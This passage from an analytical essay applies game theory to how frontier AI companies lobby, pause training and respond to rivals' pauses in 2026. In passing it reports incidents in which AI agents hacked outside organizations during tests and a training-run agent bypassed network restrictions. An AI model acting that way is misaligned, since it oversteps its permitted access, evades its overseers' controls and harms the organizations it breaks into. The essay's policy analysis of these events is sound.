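Donations are harder to dismiss than statements, but they often come from individuals. Leading the Future, a political committee that wants light national rules rather than a patchwork of state ones, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its main backers were the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. OpenAI now says it supports that law, so Brockman's donations conflict with his company's stated position. He may want strict federal rules and dislike state ones, but campaigning against the sponsor of a safety law also discourages other legislators from proposing one.

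Meta set up its own committee to support California candidates who favour light regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards. The donation was little sacrifice for Anthropic, since it was about 0.02% of the $81.3 billion the company raised when it went public in November.

Federal lobbying disclosures add little evidence. A company has to report how much it spent and which bills it lobbied on, but not whether it supported or opposed them. Its total spending may also have little to do with AI safety. Meta, for example, also lobbies on privacy, child protection and competition.

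### OpenAI's September call

On 9 September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) urged Congress to pass them before it adjourned and to apply them only to the "handful" of laboratories that build the most capable models. In *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, Stanciuc (2026) lists OpenAI's requests: common tests, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity, incident reports, monitoring for misaligned behaviour, and alignment tests that a model must pass before deployment.

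Some of these rules would add little to OpenAI's costs. It had already introduced comprehensive monitoring and a compulsory alignment test for GPT-6 Astra, so a law requiring them would mainly affect companies that had not. But OpenAI also wanted to require developers to notify anyone whose systems a model had broken into, a duty that its own recent conduct might have breached. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website that spring, and company officials had known for weeks without disclosing it.

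Lehane made the request that bears most directly on R and P. He wanted governments to set shared safety standards for when development should slow or stop, even at the expense of capabilities. His request was also the vaguest, since he named no threshold and no federal bill. Congress was unlikely to act in time, so even a company in deadlock could have asked for a limit at little risk, just as it could sign a pledge whose condition would probably not be met.

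OpenAI's record makes it even harder to infer payoffs from the call. Altman suggested to the Senate in 2023 that powerful models be licensed, but OpenAI opposed SB 1047 the next year. In March 2025, Axios (2025) wrote that leading AI companies had moved from "begging for regulation" to seeking policies for growth and for beating China. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* calls the September statement a reversal. If each position revealed a payoff order, OpenAI would have entered and left deadlock within about three years. That is possible, because the Hugging Face attack may have changed its estimate of the risk, but a simpler explanation for the earlier changes is that the company adjusted its requests to whoever was in power.

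### A compulsory wait

Amodei published his five principles for legislation on 30 November. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) lists all five. The right-hand column below shows what Anthropic was already doing.

| Proposed legal duty | Anthropic's existing practice |
|---|---|
| Assess risks before training or internally using a new frontier model, and disclose serious incidents | Risk assessments before more powerful training runs |
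| Undergo outside tests and audits, with a government power to block training or release | Outside tests, but no general outside power to block |
| Give independent evaluators employee-like access | Evaluators from METR since October |
| Wait 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps to improve its successors | A 14-day wait, as an experiment |
| Meet safety standards that rise with capability, or face a block on training or deployment | Standards that the company sets for itself |

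The first and third duties would add little to Anthropic's costs. The power to block training could stop the company against its will, and the wait would slow it on a schedule it doesn't control. These two parts of the proposal look most like a request for mutual restraint.

A developer might want the wait only if everyone has to observe it. Suppose company A finishes a model 60 days before company B finishes a similar one. If both must wait 75 days before using their models for research, A starts on day 75 and B on day 135, so A keeps its 60-day lead. If only A waits, B starts on day 60 and A falls 15 days behind. With a voluntary 14-day wait, A keeps 46 days of its lead. We would expect Anthropic's combination of a short wait now and a longer one for everybody if R exceeds P and P exceeds S, as they do in both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt.

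Critics suspect that Anthropic wants to hold back whoever is ahead. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan commentary, quotes one who thinks the company missed its own schedule and now wants competitors to wait for it. On timing alone, the example doesn't support that suspicion, because an equal wait leaves the companies in the same order. But companies whose newest models speed up research the most would lose more by waiting. According to Freedom Bunker, METR found in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and estimated that perhaps 80% of the speedup came from AI doing the research. Anthropic would then bear a large share of the loss. Google has reported early signs of the same process, so it might lose as much.

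It is uncertain how much a wait would slow developers. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers would continue with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates use a model developed by Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, so they don't confirm each other. Amodei said in September that he hoped to gain a year or two, which this wait alone would not provide.

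Chinese developers would not have to wait. Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of them. A 126-day delay would use up a third to two thirds of that lead if Chinese developers kept up their pace, though those developers might slow down too if they rely on copying American models. A company that proposes such a delay accepts some risk that foreign competitors will gain on it.

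Amodei also gave up two things that companies often want in exchange for regulation. He would let states go further than the federal law in most areas, and compliance would not protect a developer from lawsuits over harm caused by its carelessness. A company that wanted regulation for its own protection would have asked for a federal law that blocked stricter state rules and these lawsuits.

### The draft bill in October

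But six weeks earlier, Anthropic had been circulating a narrower bill in Congress. Politico obtained the draft, and Anthropic confirmed on 16 October that it was promoting the bill, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The draft would require safety frameworks, transparency reports and independent evaluation. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control.

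Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* adds that no other agency could halt a model's development, deployment or internal use, and that the bill would override state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports.

Anthropic had its own reasons to want such protection. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that export controls forced the company to suspend access to two models for almost three weeks in June. Allowing only a judge to order a suspension would make a repeat less likely. The rule would protect other developers equally, and Amodei had argued in June that any power to block models needed safeguards against political favouritism. But this part of the draft benefits Anthropic,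 and the high threshold means the bill would not restrict ordinary racing, so a developer in deadlock could support all of it.

The draft is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's public statements. In June Amodei wanted the government to be able to block models that posed "unacceptable risks", a broader test than the draft's imminent mass harm. In November he wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum standard that states could exceed, but the draft would have replaced state rules in three central areas. Anthropic, however, told Reuters that the bill reflected its June framework. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier laboratories had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

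Perhaps Anthropic asked for what it thought a divided Congress might pass, and in November described what it really wanted. Or it may have become more worried in between. The private text is still better evidence than the essay of what the company would accept, because legislators could have enacted it as written.

### The charge of building a cartel

The harshest critics think the leading companies want government help to stop competing. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that heavy rules would crush new companies, and that a slower pace would let the current leaders cut their enormous spending without fear of being overtaken. It compares the idea with a Depression-era plan by General Electric's president for trade associations to keep prices high. It also questions the evaluators' independence, because a co-founder of one of METR's funders now works at Anthropic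 and is married to its president. According to Freedom Bunker, Mark Zuckerberg has told the laboratories to police themselves without a "cartel".

An example helps to show what this charge does and doesn't dispute. Suppose two companies compete for $30 billion of revenue and split it equally if they spend the same amount on training. If each spends $10 billion, each makes a profit of $5 billion. If both cut their spending to $4 billion, each makes $11 billion. If only one cuts, it makes $2 billion, while the other takes $24 billion of the revenue and makes $14 billion. These payoffs (T = 14, R = 11, P = 5 and S = 2) make the game a prisoner's dilemma, even though nobody has to fear a catastrophe.

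So even if the critics are right about the motive, the companies would still prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. Requests for inspection don't show which motive the companies have either, since a cartel also needs to catch members who cheat. The American Conservative cites railways that lobbied for published rates so that no member could secretly undercut the others.

How a company uses the money and time it saves is better evidence of its motive. A cartel would keep the savings as profit. Anthropic says it has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and similar work and is moving more than 100 others, which fits the safety motive better, although outsiders can't easily check the figures. The charge that rules would crush small companies is weaker, because OpenAI and Anthropic both want to limit the strictest duties to frontier developers. Lehane also asked Congress not to use the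 rules to restrict open models, which compete with OpenAI's own. The charge is more plausible for medium-sized rivals, which are big enough to fall under the rules but have less money to comply with them.

Amodei's history counts against the simplest version of the charge. He recommended a testing and auditing regime to a Senate committee in 2023, when Anthropic was a small challenger and such rules would probably have burdened it more than Google. Anthropic is now a leader, and the same advice suits it better. In *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) accepts that the calls for a slower pace may be sincere but adds that the extra time would help the frontier laboratories strategically. The laboratories' critics also have interests, as Meta competes with the companies that want the rules.

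### When a private pact may be illegal

Antitrust law gives developers another reason to lobby Congress. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a pact to slow AI development as a restriction on output. If the court found that the pact had no other purpose, the pact would be automatically illegal, and a safety justification would be unlikely to change that. If the restriction were part of a legitimate collaboration, the court would weigh its benefits against its harms. A law on joint research gives only partial protection.

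In a stag hunt, two developers that trusted each other would normally need no outside penalty. But suppose the payoff is 4 for mutual restraint (R) and 3 for racing alone (T), and each developer expects lawsuits over a signed pact to lower its payoff by 1.5. Mutual restraint under the pact then yields 2.5, which is less than racing alone. The developers would ask Congress for a law or an exemption, even though neither would want to cheat if there were no risk of lawsuits. A request for legislation therefore can't show that developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, where they would need penalties to keep their word.

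Amodei has asked for both an antitrust waiver and regulation. The narrow waiver he sought in September, for certain safety conversations, might be all that developers in a stag hunt need. He also wrote that regulation is the most effective way to slow the pace because it covers companies "unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". Such companies could be tempted to cheat, as in a prisoner's dilemma, or they could prefer to race. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver", according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*.

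Antitrust law is less of an obstacle than it may seem, because it forbids agreements but lets a company slow down on its own after reading a public report that its rival has done so. Embedded evaluators could supply such reports. Altman said in September that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. Congress could test how much the law matters by granting the exemption without imposing any limits. If the companies then agreed to slow down and kept to it, fear of lawsuits had probably been holding them back. If they still asked for penalties, that would suggest they didn't trust each other, or themselves, to hold back voluntarily.

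## What do rivals do when a developer pauses?

Antitrust law lets a company slow down on its own, and both OpenAI and Anthropic did so in 2026. Their pauses can help show whether a developer prefers mutual restraint (R) to racing alone (T), which launches, pledges and lobbying mostly leave open. When one developer stops, its rival can stop too or use the time to get ahead. A rival that doesn't fear retaliation will stop only if the game is a stag hunt.

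### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic's longest pause delayed a release. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote on X in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In his November essay, Amodei claims more broadly that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or large parts of its lead for the sake of its mission. Both remarks imply that rivals kept working, since a pause reduces a lead only if they do.

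OpenAI's pauses came after its agents attacked Hugging Face. On 18 August it announced a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from scores on its work. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. It launched GPT-6 Astra six days later. Rodriguez calls the pause expensive and admirable, but adds that outside testers had told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe.

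On 20 September, an agent in a training run bypassed OpenAI's network restrictions, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI then paused other training of its most capable models. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra was halted on 28 September and that OpenAI's own researchers had raised safety concerns.

| Pause | Cause | What continued | When rivals could know | What rivals did next |
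|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds Mythos, February to June | Anthropic called it too dangerous for the public | Launches of other models | April for the decision, October for Amodei's account of the cost | Narrowed Anthropic's lead, by Amodei's account |
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks, and its largest planned run until 28 August | Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability | Safety tests of Astra | 18 August | Anthropic, Google and Meta launched models in early September |
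| Anthropic pauses higher-risk training environments for several weeks | Followed the discovery that Claude had hacked three organizations during tests | Fable 5.1 launched on 1 September | 31 August | OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models in late September, until it trusts new safeguards | An agent evaded network restrictions | ChatGPT, which got a new interface on 7 October | 25 September | Anthropic launched Haiku 5.5 on 7 October; Google launched Gemini 4 models from mid-October |
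| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, and launches GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days later | Unauthorized behaviour in internal tests | Work on GPT-6.2 | 28 September | The same launches as in the row above |
| Anthropic delays pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January | A higher standard of security and alignment; no incident | Smaller research; Fable 5.2 launched on 9 November | 26 October in outline, 30 November in full | OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 on 17 November, and Google launched Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November |
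| Anthropic makes each new frontier model wait 14 days before it aids capability research | Experiment towards a legal speed limit | Safety and security research with the new model | 30 November | OpenAI proposed limits on AI's intelligence the same day |

Google looks like the clearest case of a company that raced while others paused, but it had almost certainly trained its new models before it could have known that Anthropic would delay anything. Freedom Bunker counts four Gemini 4 "frontier models" between mid-October and 18 November and quotes a commentator who complains that Google isn't slowing down. That overstates the case a little. TecAdmin's November launch list has three Google models, which leaves one for October, and *AI #195*, a weekly post by the blogger thezvi, describes one of the new models, Hydrogen, as small.

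### Why launches are a poor guide

Rivals launched models after nearly every pause in the table, but this is weak evidence that they prefer racing alone, because a launch mostly reflects decisions that a company made months earlier. A rival would match a delay in pretraining by starting its own next run later, and outsiders would see the effect much later, if at all. For example, if OpenAI planned to start its next run in January and launch five months later, matching Anthropic's six-week delay would move the launch from June to mid-July, and outsiders could not tell in December.

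The Mythos case has a different problem, because a company that is behind has nothing comparable to withhold. OpenAI and Google could have matched Anthropic only by withholding their own models of similar ability once they had built them. By the time OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July, Anthropic was no longer withholding Mythos, so the release wasn't a response to Anthropic's restraint.

Rivals also need time to respond to a pause. If a company takes a week to decide that a pause is serious, three weeks to verify it and two weeks to bring its own training to a sensible stopping point, it can't match a pause that ends within six weeks. After OpenAI announced its August pause, its rivals had ten days before the largest run restarted. Anthropic's November delay gave them longer. Anthropic said in its share prospectus on 26 October that it would delay pretraining "for more than a month", and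 Amodei's essay came out about a month before January. The delay may also last longer than planned, since Amodei said he would extend it if safety and security progress disappointed him (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

Even with enough time, a rival that would join a long pause may sensibly ignore a short one. Suppose the rival gains one point for each week it races alone. A joint pause gains nothing until its twelfth week, when both companies finish new security systems worth 20 points to each. By matching a six-week pause, the rival gives up six points for no benefit, but by matching a twelve-week pause, it gives up 12 points and gains 20. For this rival, T > R in a six-week pause and R > T in a twelve-week pause, so we can't infer its response to the long pause from its response to the short one.

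OpenAI also had to think about Google when Anthropic delayed. Suppose the three are in a stag hunt where mutual restraint needs all of them, with the earlier payoffs that gave a threshold of two thirds (R = 4, T = 3, P = 2, S = 0). If OpenAI is sure Anthropic will hold back but gives Google only a 10% chance of doing so, its expected payoff is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 points from restraint and 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.1 from racing. OpenAI therefore keeps racing, even though it would most like all three to stop.

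These weaknesses make a failure to match weaker evidence against a stag hunt. In the earlier illustration, carrying on after a rival's verified pause lowered the probability of a stag hunt from 50% to 34%. Suppose there is only a one-in-five chance that the developer learns of the pause, believes it and can still respond. The chance of a match then falls from 0.5 to 0.1 in a stag hunt and from 0.05 to 0.01 in a prisoner's dilemma. Carrying on now lowers the probability of a stag hunt only from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.99), or 48%.

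### Did Anthropic match OpenAI?

The table also contains a possible matched pause, with Anthropic responding to OpenAI. OpenAI paused training in late September, and within about a month Anthropic had decided to delay its own training. In a comment under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Roger Dearnaley notes that OpenAI had already had to slow down by about as much because of its safety problems that autumn. If Anthropic held back because OpenAI had, it behaved as a developer does in a stag hunt.

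Amodei explained that Anthropic wanted stronger safeguards first, and he didn't mention OpenAI's pause. Anthropic also kept launching models while OpenAI's training was on hold, so it matched OpenAI's pause only in part, if at all.

Shared alarm over security incidents could explain both pauses. KTVU lists incidents at four developers that became public within about two months. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. On 30 July, Anthropic said a review of 141,000 test runs had found that Claude had hacked three organizations. On 5 August, it emerged that Meta's Muse had hacked another company in a misconfigured test. On 18 September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, Google admitted that Gemini had broken into three companies in May. Each of the four developers therefore had a reason to slow down regardless of what the others did.

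Worry about the speed of AI research may also have spread between companies. METR's evaluators worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Tech Trenches, and published their finding of faster progress on 5 November. Zvi, in *AI #194*, writes that many people shortened their forecasts in response, and that the researcher Paul Christiano now sees a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months". The report came out too late to explain a decision Anthropic announced in October, but the company could see its own research speeding up before METR published.

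Suppose there is a 40% chance that shared alarm would have made Anthropic pause whatever OpenAI did, and that otherwise Anthropic matches OpenAI's pause with the same probabilities as before, 50% in a stag hunt and 5% in a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic would then pause with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 in a stag hunt and 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.43 in a prisoner's dilemma. Seeing Anthropic pause would raise the probability of a stag hunt from 50% to 62%, compared with 91% if alarm played no part.

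Anthropic's pause of its higher-risk training environments in August is an even weaker candidate for a reply to OpenAI's announcement of 18 August. Anthropic disclosed the pause on 31 August. If it had already lasted several weeks by then, it began before OpenAI's announcement or very soon after, so Anthropic had little or no time to respond.

OpenAI's statement of 30 November was probably not a reply either. UA.News reports that it appeared a few hours after Amodei's essay, but OpenAI had probably chosen the date for its own reasons, because 30 November was also ChatGPT's fourth birthday and Pachocki had proposed common limits eight days earlier. The statement asks all developers to accept limits in future, which is different from joining Anthropic's delay.

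### Checking that a pause happened

Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the November delay happened, since nobody outside saw the original date or will see the day training starts. The blog still concludes that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That inference is reasonable, but it supports only the delay of more than a month that the prospectus disclosed, not the November and January dates.

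Even if the dates are right, Anthropic may have given up less than six weeks. A LessWrong commenter, Archimedes, asks whether the company had finished one round of pretraining and would have moved on to later stages of training anyway. If late chips or an unfinished design would have held up the run for four weeks, the decision to wait delayed it by only two. Another commenter, Jacob Young, replies that using such a public statement as cover for racing would be so egregious that someone would blow the whistle. He may be right about outright deception, but a whistleblower would have much less to report if the delay was partly chosen and partly unavoidable.

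How Anthropic is using the time is better evidence, since a company that was only waiting for equipment would not need to do most of it. Besides moving staff to safety work, Anthropic has built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems and begun to replace outside software with its own, according to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. These are Anthropic's own claims, and stronger security also protects its trade secrets, so it would want some of these measures whichever game it was playing.

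A pause on releases is easier to check than a pause on training, because customers notice when a model appears. Scripps News reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models. Rivals can watch for a breach of that pause without an inspector. But a company can still use a model it withholds from customers to build the next one.

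Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes the 14-day wait as covering research to improve the capabilities of future models. This is the hardest step to check. Safety work is exempt, so the rule depends on a distinction that Anthropic draws for itself, and Tech Trenches points out that Amodei's essay doesn't say that anyone will log which jobs use the new model. If Google adopted the same rule, its rivals couldn't verify that it was complying. They also wouldn't know if Google had already been following such a rule for a year.

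### Should one developer stop first?

In November, several writers argued about whether a company should stop without waiting for others. Scott Alexander had started the dispute with *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". Zvi quotes Alexander's definition, under which companies that take alignment seriously must stop regardless of what they expect rivals to do, their employees should quit even if they work on safety, and countries should restrict AI even if others keep racing. As Alexander defines it, SURA comes "with no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

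Alexander's first choice is a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but he doubts it will happen, so he wants to protect a fallback, Plan C. In Vitalik Buterin's summary of Plan C (*Contra Scott on SURA*, 2026), companies that care about alignment build as large a lead as they can. When AI is about to become truly dangerous, they agree among themselves to pause and put all their effort into making one system safe. They release it at the last moment before careless rivals catch up.

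If careful companies stop now, Plan C is no longer possible, because their safety researchers will have left and their lead will have passed to people who worry less. A global pause may be no closer. Anthropic had made the same argument about itself in June, warning that a unilateral slowdown could reduce safety if less cautious developers kept advancing (*Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development*, The Irish Times, 2026). Zvi disagrees with Alexander overall, but thinks his strongest point is that many of the futures that go well will probably be ones without a global pause.

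The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving answers that Alexander has picked the weakest version of the idea. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving 2026) defends a pause in which a leading company resumes training if others don't follow. The company would announce that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability research too. It would move the affected staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them. It would define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, and offer to adapt the definition with other companies and countries later.

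Suppose, for example, that there is a 10% chance of a global pause if the careful company keeps racing, and that things go well 95% of the time after a global pause. Suppose also that without a global pause, things go well 70% of the time if the careful company keeps its lead and 50% of the time if it has stopped for good. Racing then gives a 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 72.5% chance of a good outcome. The last column shows how likely a global pause would have to become for stopping to give the same chance.

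| Plan | Good outcome without a global pause, if the company races | Good outcome without a global pause, if it stops | Chance of a global pause needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop for good | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| Pause that costs half the lead | 70% | 60% | 36% |
| Pause that costs a tenth of the lead | 70% | 68% | 17% |
| Stop for good, if alignment is very hard | 20% | 15% | 16% |

The first row is the strongest version of Alexander's case, because a company would have to believe that its departure could raise the chance of a global pause from 10% to 50%. A short pause only needs to raise it to 17%. Irving's plan therefore depends on losing little if it fails, and moving staff to alignment would help by putting the lost time to use. But US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the leader could easily lose half its lead during a pause long enough for rivals to notice, verify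 and match.

The last row shows how much depends on the difficulty of alignment. Alexander told Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, that a really good version of Plan C has a 90% chance or better of working. Habryka found it "extremely wild" to expect that a lead of 6 to 12 months would be enough. Lifland thinks getting the risk very low would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. Someone who agrees with him loses little by giving up Plan C. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate hard. He would resume only if the talks failed, and then as slowly as the race allowed. His plan has the same structure as Irving's proposal, but applies to countries instead of companies.

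Irving also disputes the assumption that a conditional pause is easier to get than a unilateral one. A company that promises to stop if others do has to act on ambiguous evidence about what the others are doing, which companies seldom do. By contrast, it can simply decide to stop its own training runs. This is a good explanation of why offers like Anthropic's in June don't lead to a pause. But the company faces the same ambiguity at the end of Irving's pause, when it must decide whether others have followed. If OpenAI had announced a smaller training run instead of a pause, the company would have had to decide whether that counted. Letting each company define its own pause makes the problem worse, because rivals then have no common standard for judging it.

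Vitalik objects to Plan C on moral grounds, arguing that it amounts to the same thing as the openly domineering plan in which one side decides that it is good and accelerates to stay ahead. This similarity also makes the evidence harder to interpret. A company that sincerely follows Plan C would ignore a rival's early pause because it plans to hold back only at the critical moment. Until then, nobody could tell it apart from a company that never means to stop.

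Plan C is therefore another reason a failure to match a pause in 2026 is weak evidence that T > R. Zvi suspects the practical gap between the two camps is smaller than it looks, and Alexander's own definition of SURA excludes a pause with a plan for failure. The remaining disagreement between Alexander and Irving is mostly about how much harm a failed attempt would do, which a company could find out only by trying.

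### A cleaner test

Rivals' responses to Irving's pause would also give some evidence about their payoffs, but less than it seems. The pause ends if nobody follows, so a rival may match it just to keep the first company from racing again. With the payoffs used earlier for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a rival does so if it gives the next period at least half as much weight as the present one. The same condition holds in chicken (T = 4, R = 3, S = 2, P = 1), where a rival that keeps racing gets 4 once and then at most 2 per period, by pausing when the first company resumes.

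| Rival's game | Reply to a pause of fixed length | Reply to a pause that ends unless matched |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | Stops | Stops |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Races on | Stops if patient |
| Chicken | Races on | Stops if patient |
| Deadlock | Races on | Races on |

A pause of fixed length, which continues whatever the rival does, makes it much easier to tell the stag hunt from the other three games. The company also stands to lose more, since it has promised not to resume early. A safety campaigner should therefore prefer a pause that depends on the rival's response, which is more likely to spread, while a researcher should prefer a fixed one. The fixed pause's remaining weakness as a test is that rivals may match it to stay on good terms for the next pause.

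Anthropic's November delay is closer to the fixed version than to Irving's, because it ends when the company is satisfied with its own security and alignment, and the stated conditions don't include rivals' behaviour. In a better test, the developer would state in advance when the pause starts, when it ends and which work stops. With eight weeks' notice, a rival could change its schedule before committing chips and staff to a run. The pause would have to last long enough for a joint stop to improve safety, which meant twelve weeks in the earlier example.

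The evaluators already working inside Anthropic and OpenAI could check both halves of the test. They would confirm that the pausing company had stopped the named runs and had not shifted the same work to other projects. They would also record, before the announcement, when the rival planned to start its next large run. Suppose the rival's runs usually start two weeks behind plan, and its next one starts nine weeks behind. The extra seven weeks might be a response to the pause. But if earlier delays ranged from zero to eight weeks, a nine-week delay would be only slightly unusual, and one observation could not show whether the pause caused it. The evaluators would also have to publish the dates, which companies now keep secret.

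To rule out shared alarm as the reason rivals slow down, the pausing company could commit to one twelve-week pause in the coming year and pick the quarter at random. A hacking incident or a frightening research result would then be no more likely to fall in that quarter than in any other, so rivals that slowed down during the pause would probably be responding to it. Safety teams would dislike this plan because they want to pause when the danger is greatest. A compromise would be to pause immediately after any incident and schedule an additional pause at random.

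Better hardware could make verification much easier. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes a proposal from more than two dozen researchers to stop producing chips that can train frontier models, perhaps for ten years, and to make chips that can only run existing models because they restrict the operations needed for training. If this worked, developers would no longer have to trust one another. But a developer without training chips can't choose to race, so we couldn't infer its preferences from its restraint. Monitoring the chips that companies already have, while leaving them free to decide whether to race, would be a more useful test of which game they are playing.

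Employees may be able to verify a pause sooner than any of these, because researchers on both sides would know whether the work had really stopped. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* proposes that researchers organize within each company and make agreements across companies, which would attract less antitrust scrutiny than agreements between executives. In its example, OpenAI tells its researchers to build a type of model whose reasoning is harder to monitor, because Anthropic will otherwise build it first. The researchers ask their counterparts at Anthropic whether they would strike if Anthropic tried. Their answers would show whether the staff prefer mutual restraint to racing alone, though their executives or investors might not share that preference.

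## Whose payoffs does the evidence describe?

A company's researchers may want it to stop while its investors want it to continue. The company's choice then depends on who decides, and it need not match anybody's ranking of the four outcomes. A payoff matrix doesn't show this because it treats each developer as one player.

### A chief executive and a board who disagree

Suppose a chief executive has the payoffs of a stag hunt (R = 4, T = 3, P = 2, S = 1), while the board has those of a prisoner's dilemma (T = 4, R = 3, P = 2, S = 1). If the rival races, both want the company to race. They disagree only if the rival holds back, because the chief executive would then want the company to hold back too, while the board would want it to race to get ahead.

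| How the company decides | If the rival restrains | If the rival races | Game it seems to be playing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chief executive decides | Restrains | Races | Stag hunt |
| The board decides | Races | Races | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Training goes on unless both agree to stop | Races | Races | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Training stops unless both agree to go on | Restrains | Races | Stag hunt |

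In the last two rows, the same two people with the same preferences produce different behaviour because the default is different.

Even a chief executive who has the power to decide may yield to the board if it can dismiss him. Suppose the rival is holding back, and the chief executive gets 4 if he also holds back and keeps his job, and 3 if he races. If the board dismisses him for holding back, his successor races, and he gets 3 minus 4 for the lost job, or −1. Holding back is the better choice for him only if the chance of dismissal is below 20%. At 30% he races, even though he may have been honest when he told interviewers that he would prefer a joint slowdown.

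Anthropic's founders have less to fear from shareholders than this example suggests. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* explains that the founders collectively control a single share with 50.1% of the vote on ordinary matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body, elects directors who will form a majority of the board, but thezvi thinks the founders and employees together can overrule it. Holders of the publicly traded shares lack voting control, according to Mint's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq 100* (2026), so if Anthropic races, its founders can't easily claim that shareholders outvoted them.

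### What staff have asked for

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading developers published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 when the software developer and blogger Willison wrote about it.

The signatories asked the US government to back international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of AI that automates AI research. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi reproduces the full text and stresses that it asks for preparation, not a slowdown now. The signatories wrote that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone, which implies that P exceeds S. They also wrote that society may need the option to buy time, so they might in some future prefer mutual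 restraint to mutual racing. They didn't say what their own company should do if its rivals had already stopped, which would distinguish a stag hunt from a prisoner's dilemma.

The letter is also a poor measure of how far staff differ from their leaders. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that senior executives were among the signatories. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, both signed, and their companies endorsed the statement, so employees there took little risk by adding their names. According to a count that thezvi quotes, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed by the first evening. The staff totals come from LinkedIn and presumably include many people who don't build models. Names from Musk's company were missing, and a signature from there would have been better evidence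 of personal conviction.

Some signatories doubted that pacing would help. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes comments they published alongside their names. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted the laboratories to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. Someone who currently prefers mutual racing (P) to mutual restraint (R) could sign for Sawyer's reason, so we can't assume that all 1,324 signatories prefer R to P.

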